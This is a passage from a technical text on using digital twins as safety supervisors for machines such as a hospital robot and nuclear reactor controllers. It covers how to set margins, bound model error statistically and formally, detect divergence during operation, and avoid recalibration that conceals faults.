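
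Fidelity metrics measure how closely a twin matches reality, but some are more relevant to safety than others. A state metric compares every variable, including many that have no effect on safety. Counting how often the twin's verdict matches the real outcome is more relevant, but it counts a near miss as a complete success. The error in the safety quantity is usually the best choice because it shows the direction and size of the mistake.

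Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Digital Twins of Intelligent Systems*, similarly compare what a network of smart cameras and its twin have learned about interactions between cameras, instead of comparing their full states. This lets the twin tolerate harmless deviations and avoids unnecessary updates.

### From paired runs to a margin

The measurement can follow six steps:

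1. Choose the safety quantity and define the error as predicted clearance minus real clearance. Positive errors are the dangerous ones, because the robot has less room than the twin predicted.
2. Fix the validity domain.
3. Collect paired runs across the domain, each consisting of a real movement and the twin's forecast of it.
4. Measure how the error changes with the horizon.
5. Derive a margin that covers the dangerous errors up to the horizon the supervisor uses.
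6. Freeze the twin and the margin, and test them on fresh runs.

The hospital robot's validity domain might include speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, loads up to 80 kg, dry and damp vinyl floors, slopes up to 3 degrees, and tyres down to a stated tread depth. Testing four speeds, three loads, two floors, two slopes and two states of tyre wear gives 96 combinations. Ten runs of each, at two minutes per run, would take 32 hours. Testing combinations matters because a full load on a damp floor with worn tyres may cause a larger error than any of these conditions alone.

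A gap measured in one place may not apply in another. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its method could distinguish environments by the gap between a four-legged robot and its simulator. The robot must therefore recognise when it leaves the validity domain. It can measure its speed and load, but it may not detect a damp floor. In that case, the developer can assume every floor is damp, or the hospital can close corridors during cleaning.

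For each paired run, the twin should start from the state estimate the robot had at the time, because that is what it will use in service. Engineers can then repeat the forecast from a starting state measured independently, for example by motion capture. If this reduces the clearance error from 12 cm to 3 cm, improving the robot's sensing will help more than improving the twin's physics model.

The final test also checks whether the margin achieves the false-approval rate assumed in the risk calculation, which was 1.5% of unsafe proposals. Testing about 200 representative unsafe proposals without a false approval would support that figure with 95% confidence. If the test fails and the developer uses the results to widen the margin, those runs become calibration data, and the new margin needs a test on fresh runs.

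### Worst-case bounds

A small error at the start of a forecast can become a large one by the end. If the robot's position estimate is off by 1 cm and the error grows by 5% per step, the error reaches 1 cm × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5 cm after 50 steps and more than 1.3 metres after 100.

A worst-case bound covers every state and action in the validity domain. Let e₀ be the largest error in the starting state and δ the largest new error that the twin adds in a single step. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the twin can stretch the difference between two starting states. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If L is not exactly 1, the error after n steps is at most

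Lⁿe₀ + δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.05, e₀ = 1 cm and δ = 1 mm, the bound after 50 steps is 11.5 + 20.9 = 32.4 cm, even though a developer who tested the twin one step at a time would have seen new errors of only a millimetre. After 12 steps, roughly the hospital robot's 1.25-second horizon at 0.1 seconds per step, the bound is 3.4 cm. This smaller bound is another advantage of a short movement followed by a stop.

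The bound requires that δ and L hold everywhere in the domain, including between the tested points. Contact can break this assumption. If a wheel just clears a door sill in the twin but just catches it in reality, a difference of a millimetre changes the whole movement, and no useful value of L exists. The bound can also greatly overestimate the error, because it assumes that every new error adds in the same direction.

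### Reachset conformance

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the model. For example, the model might allow any braking deceleration between 1.2 and 2.0 metres per second squared, plus a small error in the measured position. The developer then checks that every measured behaviour of the machine lies inside the model's reachable set. Roehm, Althoff and others developed this property, called reachset conformance, to transfer safety proofs from models to real machines.

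Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, give the formal definition. A test case m consists of an intended starting state and a sequence of inputs. The model conforms to the machine if, for every test case m and every time step k,

Rₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(machine) ⊆ Rₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model),

where R is the set of outputs that each can reach. If the model's set stays clear of an obstacle, the machine must stay clear of it too. The model doesn't have to reproduce any particular path, which allows it to be simple enough to run during operation.

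An optimiser can search for the smallest uncertainty that still contains all the measurements. Lützow and Althoff note that a developer can use data to check conformance but not to prove it, because the definition of conformance covers every possible test case and the developer has only a finite number. They also note that the algorithm used to compute reachable sets during verification must be at least as pessimistic as the one used to fit the model. A developer who later switches to a tighter algorithm to reduce needless vetoes would have to repeat the conformance check.

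The uncertainty also has to be in the right part of the model. Lützow and Althoff tested their method on four simulated systems, including a model of a pedestrian. When they treated all uncertainty as measurement error, the reachable sets averaged 1.88 times the size of the true model's. When they put the uncertainty where it arose, the ratio was 1.00. For one system, the reachable sets of some models with only measurement error also failed to contain new validation runs, although they had contained all the data used to fit the models.

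Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied the method to a real six-joint robot arm. They recorded 33 minutes of movement, measuring every 4 milliseconds. They treated each measurement as the start of a new test case, which gave them 497,880 cases per joint. These cases overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of separate movements would.

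The researchers fitted six models to these data. The most detailed one included the communication delay and the software that estimates joint velocity. Its reachable sets were about a tenth to a sixteenth the size of the simplest model's, depending on the joint. They then used each model to calculate new controller settings and ran these on the arm. The models without delay produced settings so aggressive that the arm became unstable, and the new measurements no longer allowed a workable solution. Only the most detailed model still contained the new data for all six joints after the first round.

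A model built from nearly half a million measurements can still fail when a new controller moves the machine differently. In a self-supervising system, a new proposer can cause the same failure. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle of fitting, running and checking until the new data stay inside the model's reachable sets. If the machine could hurt someone, these trials need separate protection.

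### Statistical bounds

A developer who can accept a small probability of errors larger than the margin can use conformal prediction, which needs no model of how the errors arise. Suppose the developer carries out 99 calibration runs and records the largest dangerous error in each. The largest dangerous error in the next run will then be no greater than the 95th smallest recorded value, with at least 95% probability.

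If the next run comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. In general, with n calibration runs and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. Covering 99.9% of runs takes at least 999 calibration runs.

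Using the largest error over the whole horizon matters because, if the developer bounded each step separately at 95%, the chance that all 12 steps of a movement stayed within their bounds could be much lower than 95%.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. About one set in 20 gives a bound that covers less than 91% of future runs. The 95% is an average over situations too, so, like an overall false approval rate, it can hide poor protection for a group such as wheelchair users. Calibrating separately for each group solves this, but each group then needs its own runs.

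The method requires the calibration runs and the future run to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. Tyre wear breaks this condition because later runs have larger errors. The supervisor itself also breaks it, which is a more awkward problem.

### How filtering changes the errors

Suppose a developer calibrates the margin on randomly chosen proposals, and it covers the twin's error in 95% of them. The robot then works in a crowded corridor, where only 10% of proposals are safe. Out of 1,000 proposals, the margin covers the error in 950, and the supervisor approves at most the 95 of these that are safe. In the other 50, the twin overestimates the clearance by more than the margin. Suppose the supervisor approves all 50 because they appear to have plenty of room.

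The robot therefore carries out at most 145 movements, and the error exceeds the margin in 50 of them, which is at least 34%. Coverage is 95% for proposals but at most 66% for approved actions. The conformal calculation is correct for proposals, but the supervisor approves a biased selection of them. A planner that searches for actions the twin approves, as described earlier, makes the bias worse.

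A calibration on approved actions holds only for the margin in use at the time, because widening the margin changes which actions the supervisor approves. The developer would therefore have to alternate between setting the margin and collecting new runs, much as Liu and colleagues did with their controllers. Operating records alone cannot show whether vetoes were justified, because they contain no real outcomes for vetoed actions. Engineers can find out by carrying out some of those actions in a test hall with soft dummies.

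A bound that holds for every action in the validity domain avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which actions the supervisor selects. This is a strong reason to base the margin for braking and steering on a worst-case bound or a reachset-conformant model. Statistical bounds are better suited to checking that margin, or to errors with no credible worst case. Their calibration runs should use the complete system, with the proposer and supervisor switched on.

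### Measurements of the gap

The e-puck experiment showed the gap between simulation and reality only indirectly, through the difference in unsafe time. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured it directly in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, using a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium (a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech) and a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a standard simplified vehicle that moves forward and turns.

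One method drives the robot to a random position, gives it a random command, and compares the next measured state with the model's prediction. It takes the largest difference in N independent samples as the bound on the model's error. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the error in a new sample from the same distribution will fall within this bound with probability at least 1 − ε.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
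|---|---|---|
| Length of one prediction | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Samples used for the bound | 600 | 100 |
| Minimum coverage, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Successful hardware runs afterwards | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

For the wheeled robot, the measured gap was 0.198. The researchers checked this value against a larger set of samples, 2,400 in total, and it covered more than 99.5% of them. They then developed controllers in simulation, adding random errors up to the size of the gap, and ran the finished controllers on the real robots without further tuning.

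This is good evidence that a measured gap can make simulation more useful, but a safety case would need more. The 0.198 figure combines position error in metres with heading error in radians, so it can't serve as a clearance margin. The coverage also applies only to a single prediction. If errors in successive steps were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within the bound over the 200 steps of a simulated trial could be as low as 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. The hardware runs also support only modest claims, since at 95% confidence forty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and ten with up to about 26%.

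Akella and colleagues used one number for the whole domain. More recent work replaces it with a simulation-gap function, γ(x, u), which gives a separate bound for each state x and input u. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), Sangeerth and Jagtap require that

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and input, where f is a simple model's prediction for the next step and f̂ is the result from a detailed simulator. They sample states and inputs on a fine grid and train a neural network to give a value at least as large as the difference at every sampled point. They then add a constant for the points in between, which they calculate from the grid spacing and the Lipschitz constants of the network and the difference.

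They tested the method on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. A controller designed with the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one that allowed for the gap reached the target. However, on the paper's figures, the constant for unsampled points is about 0.2 metres, compared with at most 0.11 metres for the network's own bound at the sampled points. The Lipschitz constant of the difference is also estimated from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

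A year later, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extended the idea to simulators with random noise. The simulated robot collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting point when its controller was based on an older gap function, and had no collisions in 1,000 runs with the new one.

The guarantee is weaker than this result suggests because it covers only the expected trajectory, the average over all possible runs. An average path can pass 10 cm from an obstacle while individual runs hit it. The paper gives a confidence of 95.95% for the bound, but its published values don't reproduce this figure. For one coordinate, its formula gives a failure probability of 0.007/(0.01² × 1,000) = 0.07, but the paper reports 0.0028. The bound is also wide, allowing a position error of about 0.11 metres per step when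 the robot can travel at most 0.01 metres in that time. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore the stronger evidence, and they support a collision rate below 0.3% from that starting point in that simulator.

Both studies compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, not with hardware, and leave real-world data to future work. Moving to hardware may be difficult because the 2026 method repeated every combination of state and input 1,000 times. The simulator produced the wheeled robot's data in 8.7 hours, but a real robot would wear out before completing that many runs. For now, a safety case can use the idea of a bound that varies with conditions, but the bound's values have to be based on measurements from the machine itself.

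### Setting the margin

The braking example shows why the margin should vary. If the twin assumes a deceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared but the worst floor in the validity domain allows only 1.2, the required margin grows with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Predicted stopping distance | Worst stopping distance | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.10 m | 0.04 m |
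| 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.42 m | 0.17 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.94 m | 0.38 m |

A fixed margin of 0.38 metres would be safe at all three speeds, but it would keep the robot 0.38 metres away from its charging dock. A margin that depends on speed avoids this. The developer could instead run the twin with the worst braking value, which has the same effect on stopping. However, the worst value can differ between hazards. Weak brakes are the worst case for an obstacle ahead, but a nurse walking close behind is most at risk when the brakes are strong. A reachable set that includes the whole range of braking values covers both hazards.

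Margins for different errors have to be combined too. Suppose that, besides the 0.38 metres for braking, the robot needs 0.05 metres for its position estimate and 0.15 metres for an uncertain delay of 0.1 seconds. Adding them gives 0.58 metres. Engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which gives 0.41 metres. This is reasonable only for independent random errors, but a wet floor can lengthen the stopping distance and also make the wheels slip, which disturbs the position estimate. Adding the margins is safer unless the paired runs show that the errors are unrelated.

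A margin that is too wide can also reduce safety, because it causes more needless stops. The table shows the hospital robot's risk calculation for three illustrative average margins, with the other figures unchanged.

| Average margin | False approval rate | Needless stops per hour | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3% | 0.2 | 0.000034 |
| 0.4 m | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.000018 |
| 0.6 m | 0.8% | 2 | 0.000030 |

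Only the middle margin meets the target of 0.00002. If no margin had met it, the developer would have had to lower the robot's speed or reduce the twin's error, for instance by measuring the floor's friction more accurately.

Extra distance also compensates for only some of the twin's errors. In *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm placing objects where they might tip over or slide. One version of the twin used a single value for each physical property. Another simulated each placement four times with different values of mass, friction and other properties. They used a separate physics engine to simulate the actual outcome.

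A simple margin worked well for tipping. The researchers marked every position within 10 mm of a predicted collapse as unsafe. With typical landing errors of 4 mm, this margin reduced tipping failures in the single-value twin to 4.2%. The twin with varied properties but no margin failed in 38.5% of the same tests.

The margin did not reduce sliding failures, because moving an object 10 mm along the same ramp does not change whether it slides. An object on a 29-degree ramp slides if its friction coefficient is below tan 29°, or about 0.55, so a twin that uses 0.60 will wrongly predict that an object with a true coefficient of 0.42 stays in place. Varying the friction in the twin reduced sliding failures from 16.2% to 11.7% in the main trials, and its advantage grew to 18.9 percentage points in a test with a true coefficient of 0.42. Combining varied properties with an allowance for landing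 error reduced every type of failure tested to 3% or less. These results all come from simulation, but they suggest that the margin should be applied to the quantity that is uncertain.

If the margin depends on conditions, the safety case also depends on the robot identifying those conditions correctly. For example, if the robot uses a narrow margin on dry floors and a wide one on damp floors, its margin will be too narrow whenever it mistakes a damp floor for a dry one. The developer therefore has to test the floor classification as carefully as the twin, and the robot should use the widest margin whenever it is unsure. The robot can also check the grip by braking gently on an empty stretch of corridor and measuring how quickly it slows. Gentle braking shows only that the floor can provide at least that much grip, so the robot should not assume stronger braking than it has recently achieved.

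## Detecting divergence during operation

A safety margin covers the twin's error only while the machine and its surroundings stay within the conditions under which the developer measured that error. Tyres wear and floors get wet, so the supervisor must also compare its forecasts with what happens, in order to detect divergence before the robot acts on a wrong verdict. Divergence is a difference between the twin and reality that is large enough to change a verdict.

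### Turning a residual into an alarm

Engineers call the difference between a predicted and an observed value a residual. If the twin predicts that the hospital robot will move 0.75 metres in half a second and the robot moves 0.71 metres, the residual is 0.04 metres. Sensor noise makes small residuals unavoidable, so an alarm needs a threshold. To set one, the developer records residuals while the machine is working properly and calculates their standard deviation. A common threshold is three standard deviations.

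If the noise follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of residuals exceed this threshold when nothing is wrong. At 10 checks a second, there would be a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. Stopping each time would add 97 stops an hour. If one stop in 100,000 injures someone, as assumed earlier, these stops alone would cause 0.00097 injuries an hour, almost 50 times the robot's target.

The developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or by requiring several large residuals in a row. The table compares three rules at 10 checks a second, assuming errors in successive checks are independent. A "shift" is a constant error that a fault adds to every residual.

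| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations | Average time to detect a shift of 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual above 3 standard deviations | 37 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Three in a row above 3 standard deviations | About two months | 1.4 s | 0.3 s |
| One residual above 4.5 standard deviations | 4 hours | 1.5 s | 0.1 s |

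Waiting for three consecutive residuals above the threshold delays detection by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.3 metres. For the smaller shift, the added delay averages 1.2 seconds, or 1.8 metres of travel, because noise often brings one of the three residuals back below the threshold.

The two-month figure is also far too optimistic for most machines, because their errors are rarely independent. A rough patch of floor or a badly lit corner disturbs several readings in a row. If each large residual had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the three-in-a-row rule would give a false alarm about every five minutes. Developers should therefore count false alarms in long recordings of normal operation instead of calculating the rate from a bell curve.

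Averaging is better for detecting slow changes. In the model house built by Naeem and colleagues, the monitoring software averages the prediction error over a window of readings and compares the result with a fixed bound. If the noise is independent, the average of nine residuals has a third of the standard deviation of a single one, so a small but persistent shift is easier to detect. But averaging dilutes a brief, large error and lets positive and negative errors cancel. A twin that predicts 10 cm too much movement on left turns and 10 cm too little on right turns can have an average error of zero. The hospital robot could use both methods, with a high threshold for single residuals and a lower one for the average.

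### Choosing the forecast to compare

A supervisor that corrects the twin's starting state at every update can make a poor twin look accurate. Suppose the twin overestimates the robot's speed by 0.15 metres per second. Over one update of 0.1 seconds, the position error is 1.5 cm, which may be too small to distinguish from noise. Over the robot's full 1.25-second forecast horizon, the error grows to about 19 cm. The supervisor should therefore test forecasts over the full horizon it relies on.

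The robot rarely carries out a whole simulated movement, because the supervisor usually approves another one before the braking begins. To compare the twin with the robot despite this, the supervisor can store the starting state, wait 1.25 seconds and run the twin again from that state with the commands the motors actually received. Any difference between this rerun and the measured movement comes from the twin, the starting estimate or the sensors, not from a change of plan.

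The threshold also determines how large an error can persist undetected. If the alarm sounds when the robot is 3 cm from its predicted position after half a second, a constant speed error could leave it 2.9 cm off on every movement without triggering the alarm. Over 1.25 seconds, the same speed error puts the robot about 7 cm off, which the safety margin has to cover.

### NAMAC, a checker for a nuclear reactor

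The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) is one of the more fully described designs with a divergence alarm. Researchers at North Carolina State University and their partners developed it to advise operators of advanced nuclear reactors. It recommends actions and a person decides, although its developers see direct control as a possibility for small, remote reactors.

*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the first version on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in which two pumps circulate liquid sodium to cool the core. In the test accident, one pump slows to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, and the other can speed up to compensate. The fuel's peak temperature must stay below 685°C, but the study assumes that no sensor can measure it directly.

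NAMAC divides the work between four components that its developers call digital twins:

1. The diagnosis twin, a neural network, estimates the peak fuel temperature from sodium temperatures at three places.
2. The strategy twin lists possible responses, each consisting of a new speed for the healthy pump and a fuel temperature at which to start accelerating it.
3. The prognosis twin, another neural network, forecasts the highest fuel temperature that each response would lead to.
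4. The assessment twin ranks the responses by how far the forecast maximum stays below the limit.

After the pump changes speed, a discrepancy checker compares the fuel temperature from the diagnosis twin with the prognosis twin's forecast. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the checker alerts the operator and recommends a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor. NAMAC also recommends a scram if no response meets the temperature limit.

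The prognosis twin was trained on 1,024 simulated versions of the test accident. Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended running the healthy pump at its maximum, 150% of normal speed. It forecast a peak fuel temperature of 664.1°C, and the peak in the simulator was 655.5°C. Without any action, the fuel reached 698.8°C less than a minute after the fault. The forecast was good enough, and it erred on the safe side by being 8.6°C too high.

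Lin and colleagues then varied how fast the pump slowed down. When the rate matched the training data, NAMAC classified every outcome correctly, but the reported rates imply that none of those outcomes was unsafe, so this test could not have produced a false approval. When the pump slowed more gently than in training, NAMAC wrongly predicted danger in about 10% of the safe cases. When it slowed faster, which makes the accident more severe and leaves less time to correct a mistake, NAMAC made the more dangerous error of predicting a safe outcome in at least 40% of the unsafe cases.

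The researchers switched the discrepancy checker off for these trials. They say that it would detect the false predictions and recommend a scram, but the trials do not show how often or how soon it would do so. They also paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC calculated, so computing delays could not affect the results.

The design of the checker raises two further doubts. The temperature it treats as observed is a neural network's estimate, which was wrong by up to 13°C in the main test. An alarm limit below 13°C would risk false alarms, while a higher one would use up much of the 20.9°C margin that NAMAC predicted. The networks that produce the estimate and the forecast also learned from the same simulator, so an error in the simulator could affect both and leave no residual. A checker needs at least one measured quantity that does not pass through the twin, which for NAMAC could be a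 sodium temperature.

The other doubt concerns timing. The first prognosis twin forecast only the highest temperature. If that forecast is 660°C and the fuel is at 640°C but rising too fast, a checker that uses only the maximum may not detect the problem yet. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, replaced this twin with a recurrent neural network that forecasts the whole temperature curve, which allows a comparison at every step.

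The 2021 version covered a wider range of pump failures and used a simulator with more realistic pumps. Its typical error in forecasting fuel temperature was 1.7°C on the data set that supplied its training examples, and 2.6°C and 4.4°C on two others. An automatic search for better network settings cut the first error to 1.2°C but raised the others to 3.1°C and 7.0°C. Tuning a twin only on familiar conditions may therefore make it less accurate in unfamiliar ones, where the alarm is most needed.

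The new network also needs a short history of measurements. With no history, its mean squared error was 2,219, or a typical error of about 47°C. With five seconds of history, the typical error fell to about 3°C. After a restart or a gap in the sensor data, a supervisor using such a network would have to reject its forecasts until enough new readings had arrived.

The 2021 system also assumed that a failing pump loses torque linearly, but the simulated pump lost it faster. The average error was within the accepted 5%, but as in the earlier tests, errors were larger in the worst accidents, in this case at very low torque, when the flow can reverse and the pump may seize.

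### Monitors derived from a proof

NAMAC's designers choose its alarm limit. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, instead derives the alarm conditions from a safety proof. The developer first proves that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then works out which measurements are consistent with that model and produces a monitor, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. The safety proof no longer applies if the real system departs from the model, so the monitor's job is to detect such departures (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016).

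The example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. The controller chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank is filling, and it will choose again within ε seconds. The model is safe if f is at least −1 litre per second and at most (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot overflow before the next decision.

Suppose m is 100 litres, x is 98 litres and ε is 4 seconds, so the largest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor can reject the command before it takes effect. If the controller requests 0.4, the model predicts 98.8 litres after two seconds. A reading of 99.5 litres at that point would contradict this prediction, perhaps because the inlet valve is stuck too far open. The monitor would then trigger a fallback, such as draining the tank, even though the tank has not overflowed and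 the controller's command was correct.

This differs from a statistical alarm because the threshold depends on what the proof requires, not on what is unusual. A residual of any size is harmless if the proof allows for it and serious otherwise. The simple tank model allows no sensor error, so a real gauge would set off the alarm constantly. A usable model must include uncertainty in its sensors and actuators. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors reveal only partly.

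As long as the monitor's conditions hold, the safety proof applies to what the machine is doing. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with the monitors in the Simplex architecture and notes that ModelPlex also checks the physical part of the model, not only the control decisions. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof from the model to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proof does not show that the model describes the surroundings faithfully, so the monitors check that during operation.

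The guarantee after an alarm is weaker, because a monitor can detect a physical deviation only from its effects, after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe recovery only if how far reality can depart from the model has a known limit. If the tank could gain up to 0.5 litres per second more than the model predicts, it could gain 2 extra litres in the 4 seconds between checks. The controller would have to keep that much space free, so at 98 litres it could not add any water. Without such a limit, the monitor still compares the readings it receives, but safety between readings is not guaranteed, and the fallback may not work.

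A ModelPlex monitor also cannot predict a change. The past half-second of observations may fit the model even when a visitor is about to start running. The proof remains valid only if the model already allowed for people who run. For the hospital robot, the method would suit a simple braking model better than a detailed simulation of the corridor, because engineers can realistically prove the simple model safe.

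### Why agreement can mislead

Weeks of small residuals are weak evidence that the twin correctly predicts manoeuvres the robot rarely performs. Suppose the robot normally speeds up and slows down at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. It can do that equally well on a floor that allows braking at 2.0 metres per second squared and on one that allows only 1.2, so the residuals will be small on both. But the emergency stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second is 0.56 metres on the first floor and 0.94 metres on the second. The supervisor relies on the twin's forecast of hard braking in every approval, yet ordinary driving hardly tests that forecast. The hospital therefore needs to schedule full braking tests with realistic loads, away from people.

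Vetoed actions produce no outcomes to compare with the twin's predictions. If the twin starts to overestimate risk, the residuals for approved actions may stay small while the robot stops more often. An unexplained rise in the veto rate should therefore also count as a sign of divergence. The supervisor can still check some predictions after a veto. For example, it can compare a nurse's predicted path with her actual path, provided that the robot's stop did not change it.

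Even a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose the robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second on the slippery floor. After t seconds, its position differs from the forecast by 0.4t² metres. With a threshold of 3 cm and 10 checks a second, the first large residual appears after 0.3 seconds. The three-in-a-row rule then raises the alarm at 0.5 seconds, when the robot has covered 0.60 of the 0.94 metres it needs to stop. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm cannot shorten this stop and can only make the next approval more cautious. Even with a monitor, the system therefore needs a margin for errors that appear only in an emergency.

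### Recalibration that hides a fault

Updating the twin is an obvious response to growing residuals. In *Digital twins for collaboration and self-integration* (2021), Esterle, Gomes and colleagues point out that most models drift from the real system even if both start in the same state. They argue that every twin needs a component that detects this drift and chooses a remedy. This component can reset the model's state to the measured one, recalibrate parameters such as friction, or retire the model if the machine has changed too much.

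Recalibration can work well even after a sudden change. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) presents a twin for a reactor cooled by molten salt. The twin uses an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many slightly different copies of a model and shifts them towards the measurements. In one demonstration, the twin was recalibrated in real time after an abrupt change in operating conditions. The reactor had no experimental facility, so a more detailed simulation replaced the plant.

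A plant may still be unhealthy when its twin matches it again. An incubator used in digital-twin research illustrates the problem. *Digital Twin as a Service (DTaaS)* (2023) describes it as an insulated box with a heater, a temperature sensor and a controller that switches the heater on and off. The twin can adjust the controller's settings and detect anomalies, such as someone opening the box unexpectedly, but these two functions can interfere with each other.

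Suppose the room is at 20°C and the heater supplies 30 watts. With the lid closed, the box loses 1 watt for each degree above room temperature, so continuous heating would bring it to 50°C. With the lid open, it loses 3 watts per degree and would reach only 30°C. When someone opens the lid, the box becomes cooler than predicted and the residual grows. If the software then raises the twin's heat loss from 1 to 3 watts per degree, the residual disappears, which removes the evidence that the lid is open.

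The calibration becomes dangerous when someone closes the lid again. The twin still predicts that continuous heating cannot bring the box above 30°C, so a supervisor with a limit of 45°C would approve the heating. The real box would warm towards 50°C. Residuals would reappear as it warmed, but the supervisor would already have approved the heating based on a calibration that was accurate a few minutes earlier.

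Ordinary feedback control can conceal faults in a similar way. In Lim and colleagues' simulated plant, a controller adjusts the main pump's power to hold the core outlet temperature constant. If the pump wears, the temperature may stay the same while the pump uses more power. A monitor that compared only the temperature with the twin's forecast would then miss the wear, so it should also compare the pump's power.

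Slow changes are the hardest to detect. If the hospital robot's braking deceleration fell by 1% each week and the software recalibrated the twin every week, no single adjustment would look alarming. After 51 weeks, it would have fallen from 2.0 to below 1.2 metres per second squared, the lowest value for which the developer had tested the robot.

The developer can prevent this by keeping an unchanged copy of the original twin alongside the updated one. If only the updated copy matches the robot, the robot or its surroundings have changed, and the gap between the two copies shows by how much. The adjusted parameters also need alarms that trigger when they change too quickly or move too far from their original values. When a residual suddenly jumps, the software should stop recalibrating until it or an engineer has found the cause. In the incubator, a switch on the lid would immediately show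 whether an open lid was the cause.

A recalibration can also go through its own safety check. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes a control loop called MAPLE-K, which monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a change and verifies that the change is safe before carrying it out. When the change is to the twin, this check must not rely on the updated twin alone, because the twin would then be used to verify itself. One alternative is to test the updated twin against recorded movements, including emergency stops. If it no longer reproduces the recorded stops, either the update is wrong or the robot has changed since the recording, and an engineer should find out which.

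### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that the twin and reality disagree, but not which of them has changed. In Naeem and colleagues' model house, the twin's copy of the controller takes over when the physical controller breaks a rule. That is reasonable if separate evidence shows that the controller has failed. But when a self-supervising robot has a large, unexplained residual, the twin may be wrong, so the robot should rely on it less.

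Stopping for every alarm would cause many needless stops, so the response should depend on how large the residual is and how well the supervisor can explain it.

| Response | When it is suitable | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | The error is growing but is still within the tested range | Assume braking of 1.2 instead of 2.0 m/s² |
| Restrict actions | The error affects only some movements or places | Limit the speed to 0.5 m/s and avoid the damp corridor |
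| Fall back | The error is large, sudden or unexplained | Make a controlled stop |
| Hand over to a person | The robot has stopped safely but cannot find the cause | Call a technician and send the recorded residuals |

Widening the margin keeps the robot working but causes more needless stops, so it should be temporary. Lowering the speed is often better, because at 0.5 metres per second the robot can stop within about 0.10 metres even on the worst floor in its validity domain.

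The stored braking plan that the system falls back on after an alarm may also be unsafe, because the supervisor used the same twin to approve it. If the twin overestimates the brakes, the plan may allow too little distance to stop. The fallback therefore needs either a margin large enough to cover any error the monitor could have missed, or protection that does not use the twin, such as the laser scanner. NAMAC's recommended fallback, a scram, similarly does not depend on a correct forecast of what the pumps will do.

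A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in the five seconds a remote operator might need to understand an alarm. The machine should therefore reach a safe state by itself before handing over to the operator. An aircraft that cannot hover would need a holding pattern that does not depend on the suspect part of its twin.

The rule for returning to normal operation also needs care. Naeem and colleagues' system gives control back to the physical controller once it has met its rules for a set period. The same rule would be unsafe for a parked robot, because the twin's prediction of no movement will be correct even if the brakes are faulty. The hospital robot should first drive slowly along an empty stretch of corridor and brake hard, then return to full speed only if the twin predicted the stop correctly.

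## Learned twins and learned proposers

The safety argument so far has mostly relied on engineers having built the twin from known physics and being able to measure its parameters, such as friction. Learned models can replace the proposer, the twin or both, and the two replacements weaken different premises.

An AI proposer changes which actions the twin has to check, but not the twin's predictions. A language model may suggest movements outside the validity domain, or complete a task in a way the designers of the safety criterion did not foresee. The supplier of a commercial model can also change it at any time, and the developer would then have to measure the false approval rate again. *CoEnv*, the tabletop system in which a language model programs several robot arms, relies on two commercial models and warns that their behaviour may differ between versions.

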